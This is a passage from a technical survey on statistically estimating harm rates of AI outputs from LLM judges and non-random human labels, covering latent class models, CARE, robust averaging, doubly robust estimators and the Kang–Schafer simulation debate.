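T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)D₁D₂D₃

The Youden indices cancel in the ratio

T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

so the evaluator can solve for θ. The sign of T shows whether θ is above or below one half, provided each judge flags harmful outputs more often than safe ones. Without that assumption, swapping "harmful" and "safe" would fit the data equally well.

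What identifies harm here is agreement. The model attributes everything the judges have in common to the true label, so it also counts a shared mistake as truth. Consider two systems:

- In the first, 5% of outputs are harmful. Each of three judges independently flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest.
- In the second, no outputs are harmful, but 5% discuss a dangerous topic responsibly. Each judge independently flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest.

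The judges' scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no method that uses only the scores can distinguish a harm rate of 5% from a harm rate of zero. Adding more judges with the same weakness, or scoring more outputs, would not help. A person who labelled 100 random outputs would find about five harmful ones in the first system and none in the second.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes this problem in medical testing, where different tests often measure the same biomarker and ignoring the resulting dependence can bias the estimated prevalence. The evaluator can allow for some dependence, but Ameur and colleagues show that the amount cannot be determined from three judges' verdicts alone. In their simulations, the label-free estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as dependence grew.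 With human labels for a random 10% of outputs, the average error stayed at or below one point.

Asking one judge the same question repeatedly is even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven models that checked answers against a reference. On the balanced part of the benchmark, where half the answers were correct, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard latent class model treats the verdicts as independent, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. Adding a parameter for correlation between verdicts raised coverage to 90% on the balanced part. Unless some items have human labels, the improved model still assumes that the judge accepts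 correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models shared errors explicitly. It assumes that the judges' scores reflect both a hidden quality and hidden confounders, which are other influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. The method has two versions.

The version for graded scores splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into a sparse part, representing direct links between particular judges, and a part with a few strong patterns, representing the hidden influences. It takes the strongest pattern to be quality. The version for yes-or-no quality sorts the judges into three groups that are independent once quality and the confounder are known. It then extends the three-judge argument to four hidden states, one for each combination of quality and the confounder,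 but still needs a rule for deciding which states count as good.

CARE relies on those rules to identify the truth. Zhao and colleagues argue that quality usually causes the strongest shared variation, and suggest using a small set of human-rated examples where it may not. In the second system above, the topic would cause the strongest shared variation, so CARE would mistake it for harm. The version for graded scores also cannot detect when every judge is too harsh by the same amount, because that does not change the covariances.

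CARE improves on simpler ways of combining judges. With 11 to 20 small models as judges, it had the lowest error on all six datasets of graded scores, up to 26.8% below majority voting. It was also the most accurate on five of six classification and preference datasets, including one of toxic comments, where its accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 73.9% for the next-best method. The exception was a test of which of two responses was safer. These results measure accuracy on individual items, not the error in an estimated rate.

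### Protecting the average from a broken judge

Robust averaging addresses a narrower problem, in which a minority of judges give wildly wrong scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average of the judges' scores with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. An algorithm finds this point by repeatedly averaging the scores, giving less weight to those further from the current answer. When each judge gives several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone, the method can detect an odd combination even if each score looks normal.

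When software cannot read a judge's reply, it may record a zero, which would mean "safe" on a harm scale. This happened to 0.6% of scores on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where it affected 33% of the smallest judge's scores.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges and deliberately corrupted some of the scores. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extreme values, the typical error of one panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and 1.45 with the average. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's.

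The guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the scores are corrupt and the rest are centred on the truth. With three judges, the method can tolerate one corrupt score but not two. For yes-or-no verdicts from an odd number of judges, the median is the majority vote, so it does not correct mistakes that most judges share. *RoPoLL* covers correlated judges, but still assumes that the uncorrupted ones are right on average.

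### Choosing between the approaches

| What the evaluator has | Suitable method | What the estimate relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the target outputs | Recalibrated judge or PPI++ | The random draw |
| Very few such labels | Constrained maximum likelihood, checked against PPI++ | Bounds that contain the judge's true error rates |
| Labels only from a set with a different harm rate | Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity that carry over |
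| No labels, and judges that share biases | CARE | Harm causing the strongest shared pattern |
| No labels, and judges that occasionally malfunction | Geometric median | Most scores being centred on the truth |

Ameur and colleagues recommend using human labels on a random sample by default, and a panel of judges to check how much the answer depends on assumptions. Zhang and Martinez likewise say that methods based on a random labelled sample need fewer assumptions for estimating an overall rate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share.

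Using older labels for the Rogan–Gladen correction is easiest to defend when harm is common, as in many red-teaming tests. At a harm rate of 20%, a one-point change in the judge's specificity moves the estimate by only 0.9 points. At a harm rate of 1%, the same change is enough to make the estimate negative or double it. Checking for such a change by measuring specificity on the new outputs, with a standard error of 0.3 points, would take about 5,000 labels. Without any judge, a random sample of that size would estimate the harm rate with a standard error of 0.14 points.

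## What if the labelled outputs were not chosen at random?

Developers often have thousands of human labels for outputs that were not chosen at random. Reusing these labels saves money, but the evaluator no longer knows the labelling probability π(X). A wrong model can then bias the estimate, not just widen the interval. Statisticians designed doubly and multiply robust estimators to solve this problem.

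### How labels become unrepresentative

Each common source of labels favours certain outputs:

| Source of labels | Outputs it favours | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Those that upset someone enough to report them | An assumption about how reporting depends on harm |
| Review of flagged outputs | Those that a judge flagged | Some labels on unflagged outputs |
| Audits of judge disagreements | Borderline ones | The judges' scores and the sampling rates |
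| Rating panels with dropout | Those that raters were willing and able to rate | Records of what led raters to drop out |
| Tests of an older system | Those the older system tended to produce | Enough older outputs that resemble the new ones |

For *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters labelled 240 responses from an audit of judge disagreements, which also balanced successful and failed attacks. Their final labels were 74 safe, 108 ambiguous and 58 harmful. The harmful share is 24% if ambiguous responses count as safe, 44% if the evaluator drops them and 69% if they count as harmful. None of these figures estimates a harm rate, as the paper warns. Across all 720 responses to attacks in the study, the three judges put the rate between 33% and 43%.

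The sampling also affects how accurate the judges appear. They matched the humans on 67% to 78% of the 132 responses with a clear human label. Across all 720 responses, two of the judges agreed with the third judge 84% and 88% of the time, so all three agreed on at least 72%. A random sample would have contained more of these cases, which are probably easier. Someone who knew how much more often the audit had picked disagreements could correct for this by weighting, because the judges' verdicts are part of X.

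To check whether labels are representative, Song and colleagues suggest comparing the characteristics of labelled and unlabelled outputs. One measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Judges' scores are useful for this comparison. If a judge flags 40% of the labelled outputs and 8% of the rest, the labelled outputs are clearly not a random sample. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they are representative, because the comparison covers only X.

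### Labels from a different population

Guerdan and colleagues deal with two of these problems together. The people and outputs in an evaluation may differ from those in actual use, as when young crowdworkers rate a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older. Some raters also fail attention checks or give up, perhaps because the content is disturbing.

Their method distinguishes a source population, which supplied the human labels, from a target population, which has none. Each observation pairs an output with a rater, so X describes both, and R is 1 if the rater completed the rating. J is a persona rating, the score a language model gives when its prompt asks it to answer as a person with the rater's characteristics. With N_s source pairs and N_t target pairs, the estimator is

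θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ m̂(Xᵢ, Jᵢ) + (1/N_s) Σ Rⱼ α̂(Xⱼ) (Yⱼ − m̂(Xⱼ, Jⱼ))

where the first sum covers the target and the second covers the source. This is the usual doubly robust formula, except that the predictions come from one population and the residuals from another. The weight α(X) is ω(X)/π(X), where ω(X) is how many times as common X is in the target as in the source. For example, suppose role-play makes up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, and raters complete 75% of their role-play ratings. Then ω is 3, π is 0.75, and each completed role-play rating gets a weight of 4.

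The method requires ignorable selection and positivity within the source, in addition to the earlier assumption that similar raters judge the same content alike in both populations. Every kind of output and rater in the target must also occur in the source.

For the confidence interval to be valid, the product of two errors must become small enough:

‖α̂ − α‖ × ‖m̂ − m‖ must shrink faster than 1/√N_t

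Here ‖ ‖ means the root-mean-square error. The product limits the bias, as in the bias formula for doubly robust estimators. The bias has to become negligible compared with the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_t. With 10,000 target pairs, 1/√N_t is 0.01, so two errors of 0.1 each, whose product is also 0.01, would be slightly too large. Neither model has to be exactly right, so the evaluator can use flexible machine learning methods whose errors shrink slowly as the data grow.

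The condition is stricter than "one right model is enough" in another respect. If m̂ converges to a wrong function, its error stops shrinking. The error in the weights must then shrink faster than 1/√N_t, but even when the weights come from a correctly specified model fitted to data, their error usually shrinks only at the rate 1/√N_t. The estimate would still be consistent, but its interval could have the wrong coverage. Poor persona ratings don't break the condition directly, because they are only inputs to m̂, but they can make m̂ converge more slowly.

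### Estimating the weights directly

The obvious way to get α̂ is to estimate ω and π separately and divide. When X describes text, both estimates are noisy, and dividing by a small π̂ magnifies the noise. Guerdan and colleagues instead look for a function β(X) that minimises a "Riesz loss":

(average of Rβ(X)² over the source) − 2 × (average of β(X) over the target)

If one kind of output has share s of the source and share t of the target, it contributes sπβ² − 2tβ to the loss. This contribution is lowest at β = t/(sπ), which equals the weight ω/π. For role-play in the example, the contribution is 0.075β² − 0.6β, which is lowest at β = 4. Minimising the loss therefore gives the weight without dividing one estimated function by another.

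The loss is also related to the matching conditions of Han and Wang. If β is a linear combination of chosen characteristics, minimising the loss makes each characteristic's weighted average over the completed source ratings equal its average in the target. Unlike Han and Wang's weights, these weights are linear, as in Chan's regression version, so they can be negative unless the evaluator prevents it.

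### How well the correction worked

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets:

- **Synthetic.** They generated all the data, so they knew the true weights and the true outcome model.
- **PRISM.** This set has 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. In the source, users had instructions to raise controversial topics, while in the target they had none. GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings, 50 for each conversation.
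- **DICES.** This set has 300 conversations, each with 25 real human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. Safety experts had found one type of harm in each source conversation and several types in the target ones.

For the last two, they turned each exchange into 15 numbers with a text-embedding model and a compression method. They made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ratings. They then varied the quality of the persona ratings, the difference between the populations and the dropout rate. Their dropout rates resembled real ones. The original DICES study excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks, and in PRISM 104 of 1,500 people gave no ratings after the opening survey.

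The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals across these settings, with 40 trials of each:

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the source labels | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Persona ratings alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPI++ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RePPI, a recalibrated form of PPI | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Weighting alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Predictions alone | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
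| Doubly robust, ω and π estimated separately | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The PPI++ intervals almost never covered the true value, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong number. On DICES they were 0.03 points wide on average, while the PPI++ estimates were off by 0.06. The best doubly robust version had intervals three times as wide and an average error of 0.02. Weighting alone did worst on PRISM, where it was off by 25 points on the 100-point scale.

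A doubly robust formula didn't guarantee good results. With separately estimated weights, its intervals covered the true value less often on DICES than those of RePPI, which ignores the difference between the populations. Even the best version had coverage below 95% on both sets of real conversations. When Guerdan and colleagues varied the persona ratings, its coverage there was adequate only if the correlation between persona and human ratings was about 0.65 or higher. On DICES, that correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5 personas and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini personas. Several of the language models they tried still gave about the same coverage as artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

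The PRISM result shows that the method can correct for a change of topic and for dropout, but it provides little evidence about human raters, because a model generated the ratings being estimated. DICES provides better evidence about harm, though the target there was an average score for conversations already known to be harmful, not a rare yes-or-no outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a paper on evaluating predictive models, also builds a doubly robust estimator that corrects for selective labels and a change of population together.

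### Outputs that had no chance of a label

Weighting can make a rare kind of labelled output count for more, but it cannot represent a kind that nobody could have labelled. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. One judge, StrongREJECT, scored every output, and people labelled only outputs that it had flagged. The paper gives cost as the reason, because most attack attempts fail and one method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

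The paper's abstract gives the number of human labels as 6,642, but a later passage gives 6,442. The first figure is right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 outputs and a labelling company's workers labelled 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, giving the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Humans therefore found harm in only 21.6% of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which is the judge's precision.

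Four other judges then scored a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of one model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of another's. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem, and for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

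These accuracy figures apply to outputs that another judge had already flagged, which are harder to judge than a random selection. For example, suppose two judges each catch 90% of harmful outputs and falsely flag 5% of safe ones, and that they share half of their false flags but miss harms independently. On equal numbers of randomly chosen harmful and safe outputs, the second judge would be right 92.5% of the time. On equal numbers of harmful and safe outputs that the first judge had already flagged, it would still catch 90% of the harmful ones but would pass only half of the safe ones, so its accuracy would be 70%. The audit is strong evidence that judges share false flags, but weaker evidence about their accuracy on all outputs.

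To correct reported attack success rates, the paper multiplies them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this turned the attack with the highest reported success rate into the one with the lowest. The correction removes false flags but adds nothing for missed harms. For a rate per output, the full calculation is

θ = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × harmful share of unflagged outputs

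The first term alone is a lower bound on the harm rate. If a judge flags 10% of outputs and has a precision of 22%, at least 2.2% of outputs are harmful. If 5% of the unflagged outputs are also harmful, they add 0.9 × 5% = 4.5 points, and the harm rate is 6.7%. With labels on flagged outputs alone, the harm rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 92.2%. The ranking of attacks could also be wrong if the judge misses more harm from some attacks than from others.

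Every labelled output in this case carries a flag, so no weights can bring the flag rate in the labelled sample down to 10%. A multiply robust estimator therefore fails visibly if the evaluator includes the flag as a candidate. If the evaluator leaves it out, the estimator may return an answer near 22% with no warning.

A small random sample of unflagged outputs narrows the range considerably. If people label 300 and find none harmful, the 95% binomial bound described earlier limits the harmful share of unflagged outputs to 1.0%. Unflagged outputs then add at most 0.9 percentage points to the harm rate, which caps it near 3.1% if the precision is known. If the evaluator had estimated the precision from 300 flagged outputs, the cap would rise to about 3.8% to allow for uncertainty in both groups. Labelling thousands more flagged outputs instead would leave the upper limit above 90%.

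### When selection depends on harm itself

User reports raise a harder problem, since people report outputs partly because they are harmful. Suppose a system produces 200,000 outputs, of which 5% are harmful. Users report 10% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the safe ones, and staff label every reported output. A judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of safe ones, and these rates are the same for reported and unreported outputs.

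| | All outputs | Reported, harmful | Reported, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,500 | 900 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 181,500 | 100 | 1,805 |
| Total | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

Among the reported outputs, 34.5% are harmful. A doubly robust estimator that uses the judge's flag estimates that 90.5% of flagged outputs and 5.2% of unflagged ones are harmful, which gives 13.1% overall, still far above the true 5%. The check that Bang and Robins suggested would not help, because the weighted estimate and the average prediction are also 13.1%. All three estimates assume that harmful and harmless outputs with the same flag status are equally likely to be reported.

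Adding judges does not remove the bias from non-random labelling. A second, equally good judge with independent errors would lower the estimate only to 9.7%, and one that shared the first judge's errors would help less.

Song and colleagues found the same weakness in data on house prices. They made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to be in the labelled sample, and used six methods to estimate how price depends on income and other characteristics. All six methods, including PPI, PPI++ and using the labels alone, gave biased results, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) explains that when labelling depends on the label, the labelled data can differ arbitrarily from the population, so inference needs some additional structure. An instrumental variable is one option. For instance,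 a developer could make the report button more prominent for randomly chosen users, which would change how many outputs they report but not how harmful the outputs are.

### Using a judge under a different assumption

Without such structure, only wide bounds are possible. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) starts from the worst case, in which the unlabelled outcomes could all be as low or as high as the scale allows. For a harm rate, the lower bound counts every unlabelled output as safe and the upper bound counts them all as harmful. In the example, these bounds are 0.5% and 99.05%.

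A judge's score can narrow the bounds if, among outputs with the same true label and the same X, it is unrelated to which outputs get labelled. Chen and colleagues call such a score a weak shadow variable. The condition can hold even if users report harmful outputs more often than safe ones, as long as the judge is equally likely to flag the harmful outputs they report and those they don't, and likewise for safe outputs.

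For a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no judge, the method reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge's sensitivity among reported outputs is 900/1,000 = 90%, and its specificity is 1,805/1,900 = 95%. Under the condition, both figures also hold for all outputs. The judge's overall flag rate is 9.25%, so the estimated harm rate is (9.25% − 5%)/85% = 5.0%, which is correct. The doubly robust estimator gave 13.1% with the same judge and data because it makes a different assumption about reporting.

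This assumption could easily be wrong too. Safe answers on alarming topics may attract both user reports and false flags from the judge. If the judge's specificity were 90% among reported safe outputs and 95% among all safe outputs, the correction would give a harm rate of −0.9%.

With graded labels, one yes-or-no judge usually isn't enough to determine the average, but it can narrow the range of possible averages. Chen and colleagues use linear programming to find the lowest and highest averages consistent with the data. If every judge meets the condition, each additional judge adds constraints, so the range can only shrink or stay the same.

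A test of the method used 3,300 customer-service conversations that annotators had rated from 1 to 5, with language models simulating which customers would leave a rating. Using a judge reduced the average width of the range from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average. Prompts that asked for an outside auditor's view gave narrower ranges than prompts that asked the judge to imitate a particular customer. Imitating the customer could make the score more informative about satisfaction, but also about whether that customer would respond, which violates the condition. The test shows what the method can do when the condition nearly holds. It doesn't show how often the condition holds for harm reports, because the simulated customers may not behave like real ones and satisfaction is not harm.

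### Sensitivity analysis

Because the data cannot confirm either assumption, the evaluator should report how the answer changes as the assumption weakens. Suppose users are k times as likely to report a harmful output as a safe one with the same X. The odds of harm among reported outputs are then k times the odds in the population. In the example, the reported odds are 1,000 to 1,900, which gives:

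| k | Implied harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% |
| 2 | 20.8% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 2.6% |

To argue from these reports that the harm rate is below 10%, the evaluator would have to defend the claim that users are at least about five times as likely to report a harmful output as a safe one.

Chen and colleagues offer a similar analysis for estimates that use a judge. Among outputs with the same label and X, they let the odds of being unlabelled at each judge score differ from the overall odds by a factor of up to e^ρ. Setting ρ to zero restores the original condition. In the example, their formula gives 5.0% when ρ is 0, 4.4% to 5.6% when ρ is 0.1, and 1.2% to 7.7% when ρ is 0.5. A ρ of 0.5 lets the odds differ by a factor of up to 1.65, which is enough to make 2,900 labels and 200,000 judge scores less informative than 500 random labels. The random labels would give an interval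 of roughly 3% to 7% with no assumption about what users report.

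## What if every model is partly wrong?

When the labelling rule is unknown, doubly and multiply robust estimators are consistent only if some model, or some combination of the candidates, is exactly right, and models of human labels rarely are. Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use partly because the bias should be small if either model is nearly right. Kang and Schafer tested this in 2007 with two nearly right models, and the doubly robust estimate was far worse than one from a plain regression.

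### Two nearly right models

Both Li and colleagues and Chan and Yam later reused this simulation for their multiply robust estimators. The true mean is 210. About half of the outcomes are missing, and these average 220, while the observed ones average 200. The analyst sees only distorted versions of the four variables that the outcome depends on, and uses them to fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the probability of being observed.

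Both models are wrong, but neither looks wrong. In one sample of 200, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance and its residuals showed no obvious problem. The fitted values of each model had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right model. Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each, Kang and Schafer found:

| Estimator, with wrong models | Bias | Root mean squared error | Median error |
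|---|---|---|---|
| Regression predictions alone | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting alone | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Doubly robust, Bang and Robins's regression version | −7,527 | 230,000 | 5.75 |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so a few huge errors can dominate it. They don't affect the median error, but the two doubly robust estimators did worst on that measure too. The standard doubly robust estimator's root mean squared error was at most 1.75 when at least one model was right. When both were wrong, it was 12.96 with samples of 200 and rose with more data.

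### A few enormous weights

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and looked at the worst samples. In one of them, an observation had a true chance of about 1 in 39 of being observed, but the wrong selection model put it at 1 in 17,068. It therefore had a weight of 17,068 in a dataset of 1,000, and each point of error in its prediction moved the estimate by 17 points. The doubly robust estimate for that sample was −2,213, while the regression predictions averaged 206. Leaving out this sample and one other reduced the estimator's variance from 6,854 to 890.

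A handful of samples matter so much that the size of the failure is uncertain. Three simulations with the same design gave root mean squared errors of 157 (Kang and Schafer), 84 (Robins and colleagues) and 73 (Chan and Yam). Robins and colleagues warn that 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure the bias or variance of such an estimator reliably.

Bang and Robins's regression version, which uses 1/π̂(X) as a predictor, fails for a related reason. In a typical sample, the largest value of 1/π̂(X) was about 80 among cases with observed outcomes and 1,800 among those with missing outcomes, so the regression had to extrapolate far beyond the data used to fit it. Chan's multiply robust regression uses the same kind of predictor, so it is vulnerable to the same problem.

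Kang and Schafer's *Rejoinder* (2007) shows that plain regression's predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and that these errors nearly cancelled among the missing outcomes. This cancellation, rather than extreme weights, explains why plain regression did so well. The missing outcomes were on average 1.68 above their predictions and made up half the population, so the bias was −0.84. Least squares makes the unweighted residuals of the observed outcomes average exactly zero, so the doubly robust correction came entirely from the weights, and it tended to move the estimate in the wrong direction.

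Robins and colleagues argued that the simulation happened to favour regression. To show this, they reversed it, hiding the outcomes that had been observed and revealing those that had been missing. Their results for 1,000 observations, with both models wrong, give these root mean squared errors:

| Estimator | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression predictions alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Weighting alone, weights not normalised | 204 | 2.5 |
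| Standard doubly robust | 84 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, correction weights normalised | 14 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, regression fitted with weights 1/π̂ | 3.3 | 3.1 |

In the reversed simulation, regression did worse than every doubly robust estimator. Simple weighting, which had done worst in the original simulation, did best. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, also pointed out that it is just as easy to design a simulation in which regression fails. Kang and Schafer replied that they had never argued for using regression routinely, and had expected their simulation to show the benefits of using two models. They objected to Bang and Robins's recommendation because it came without a warning about extreme weights.

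Even when both models are wrong, a doubly robust estimate can do about as well as the alternatives. In Bang and Robins's own simulation, it was about as biased as they were. Nearly all the fitted selection probabilities in large samples were between 0.25 and 0.5, so weights seldom exceeded 4. A simulation in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Marginal Cumulative Incidence Curves for Competing Risk Analysis* also found that the doubly robust estimator performed much like weighting or regression alone when both models were wrong. For an evaluator, the danger comes from weights that vary greatly, not from large weights in themselves. Labelling 500 of 100,000 outputs at random, for example, gives every label the same weight of 200.

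### Keeping the weights under control

The simplest remedy is to truncate the fitted probabilities. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an example in which the estimated treatment effect was about −0.02 with regression and the doubly robust estimator, −0.16 with normalised weights and −1.52 with unnormalised weights. Keeping the probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 brought the normalised estimate much closer to the first two, but the unnormalised estimate remained an outlier. These limits would not suit a harm study in which people label 1% of outputs, because nearly every probability would be below 0.1. Any limit also introduces some bias. If the lowest allowed probability is 1% and an output's true probability is 0.1%, its label counts for a tenth of what it should. Kang and Schafer note that deleting the observations with the largest weights is worse, because they are the most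 informative about the missing outcomes.

Tsiatis and Davidian suggest using the doubly robust formula where π̂(X) is above some small threshold and only the prediction where it is below. They also suggest shrinking the fitted probabilities towards a common value.

Robins and colleagues recommend bounded estimators, which cannot give an impossible harm rate. If one labelled output among 1,000 is harmful and its fitted probability of being labelled is 1 in 17,000, weighting alone gives a harm rate above 1,700%. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but a single output could still hold nearly all the weight and push the estimate close to either limit. Tan (2008, *Bounded, Efficient, and Doubly Robust Estimation with Inverse Weighting*) and Cao, Tsiatis and Davidian (2009, *Improving efficiency and robustness of the doubly robust estimator*) developed other doubly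 robust estimators to address these problems.

Calibrated weights, such as Han and Wang's, are also less prone to extreme values. *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (2015) tested one such method on Kang and Schafer's design and found less bias than with conventional doubly robust estimators when both models were wrong. Chan and Yam compared calibration with one and with two outcome candidates. The second candidate added square roots of the distorted variables and their interactions, and was also wrong. They then made the outcome regression worse by adding an interaction to the true outcome. The root mean squared errors for 1,000 observations were:

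| Estimator, all models wrong | Original outcome | Outcome with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Regression predictions alone | 1.72 | 3.58 |
| Standard doubly robust | 73.42 | 45.63 |
| Calibrated, one outcome candidate | 3.28–4.56 | 2.18–2.45 |
| Calibrated, two outcome candidates | 1.67–1.85 | 1.72–2.05 |

The ranges cover three rules for choosing the weights. Adding a candidate helped even though none was right, because a combination of two wrong models can come closer to the truth than either alone. It doesn't always help. In another of Chan and Yam's simulations, described earlier, a second wrong candidate doubled the bias. With wrong models, the 95% confidence intervals from calibration covered the true mean 94% to 95% of the time with 200 observations, but only 91% to 92% with 1,000, because the standard error shrank and the bias did not.

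Another approach changes how the analyst fits the two models. *Data-Adaptive Bias-Reduced Doubly Robust Estimation* (Vermeulen and Vansteelandt, 2016) develops a procedure for cases where both are wrong. *Honest data-adaptive inference for the average treatment effect under model misspecification* (2017) extends it to models with many variables. The method picks parameter values such that small changes to them hardly affect the bias. At these values, the bias is at a minimum in some directions and at a maximum in others, so it will usually be moderate but may not be small.

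### When both judges miss the same pattern

Controlling the weights does not help if the candidates leave out something important. In the earlier two-judge example, A flags 300 of 1,000 outputs and B flags 200, including 150 that A also flags. People label ten outputs that both judges flag, 40 that only A flags, 40 that only B flags and ten that neither flags. Suppose again that 80% of the outputs flagged by both judges are harmful and 5% of all others are. The true harm rate is then 16.25%, while the rate among the labelled outputs is 12.5%.

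The earlier estimate of 7.1%, from empirical likelihood weights that match both flag rates, is further from the truth than the labelled average. A flagged half of the labelled outputs but 30% of all outputs, and B flagged half of the labelled outputs but 20% of all outputs. The method therefore reduces the weight of outputs that either judge flagged. It reduces the weight of outputs that both flagged twice, to 2.8% of the total, although they were already underrepresented, at 10% of the labelled outputs and 15% of all outputs.

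The two matching conditions don't rule this out. If all outputs with the same flags get equal weight, the conditions allow the group with both flags to have from 0% to 20% of the weight, so the estimate can be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Empirical likelihood selects one value from that range by a criterion unrelated to harm. Chan's regression on the two flags allows negative weights, and its expected estimate is −6.25%.

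Adding more candidates of the same kind would leave the estimate at 7.1%. The number of flags, the average of the two flags and a linear regression on both are all linear combinations of A's flag and B's flag, so any weights that match the two flag rates already match these. Similarly, the estimate in the role-play example would still be 28.2% with ten judges if all of them passed every harmful role-play answer, as judge A did.

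Adding the product of the two flags as a candidate brings the estimate back to 16.25%. The product is 1 only when both judges flag an output, so matching its average gives that group its true 15% share. Adding the known labelling probabilities instead has the same effect. Any other candidate that is not a linear combination of the two flags would also work, even a poor one, because there are only four patterns of flags and three conditions fix the weights of all four groups. Ten judges can produce 1,024 patterns, so one extra candidate would leave most of the weights undetermined.

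The wrong estimate also looks more precise, with a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points compared with 4.9 after adding the product, because it puts less weight on the small group where harm is concentrated. With ten times as many outputs and labels, its 95% interval would run from about 5% to 9%, well below the true rate. Robins and colleagues raised this problem in 2007, when they proposed looking for estimators that remain consistent if any one of m models is right. They were willing to accept much wider intervals in return, since the usual interval doesn't account for the possibility that every model is wrong.

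### What a nearly right model is worth

The earlier bias formula for doubly robust estimators is

E[(π(X)/π̂(X) − 1)(m(X) − m̂(X))]

so two small errors multiply into a much smaller one. In the two-judge example, take the outcome model that predicts 5% for every output. It is right except where both judges flag, and the bias is then the error in that group's share of the weight times the error in its predicted harm rate. The table shows how far the estimate falls below the truth, in percentage points:

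| Weight on outputs with both flags (true share 15%) | 80% of them harmful | 15% of them harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 14% | 0.75 | 0.1 |

An evaluator with a rough idea of how staff chose outputs and a rough model of harm can therefore get a good estimate even if neither is exactly right. But more data will not remove the remaining bias. *Doubly robust estimation for conditional treatment effect* (2020) shows, for a related estimator, that the bias generally persists when both models have fixed errors.

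Multiplying the two errors helps only while the error in the weights is small. The observation with a weight of 17,068 instead of 38.7 has a π/π̂ of 441, so the formula multiplies its prediction error by 440. *A First Course in Causal Inference* says the estimator may be "doubly fragile" for this reason.

The formula also shows when two wrong models are better than one. The bias of weighting alone is E[(π/π̂ − 1) × m], which has the same first factor but m(X) in place of the prediction error, so adding a moderately good outcome model usually improves on weighting alone. Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators*, reach a similar conclusion and advise care with the selection model because its error enters the bias of every estimator they study. The bias of predictions alone is E[m̂ − m], which contains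 no weights. Prediction errors of opposite sign can cancel in that average but no longer cancel once the weights are applied, as happened in Kang and Schafer's simulation.

### Checks an evaluator can run

**Weight sizes.** If the selection model is right, the weights 1/π̂(X) of the labelled outputs should add up to roughly N, the total number of outputs. In the sample with the estimate of −2,213, one weight alone was 17 times N. A common summary is the effective number of labels,

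(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals the actual number when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single label dominates. This check detects extreme weights but not missing patterns. In the two-judge example, the 100 labels have an effective number of 33 under the weights that give 7.1% and only 22 under those that give the right answer.

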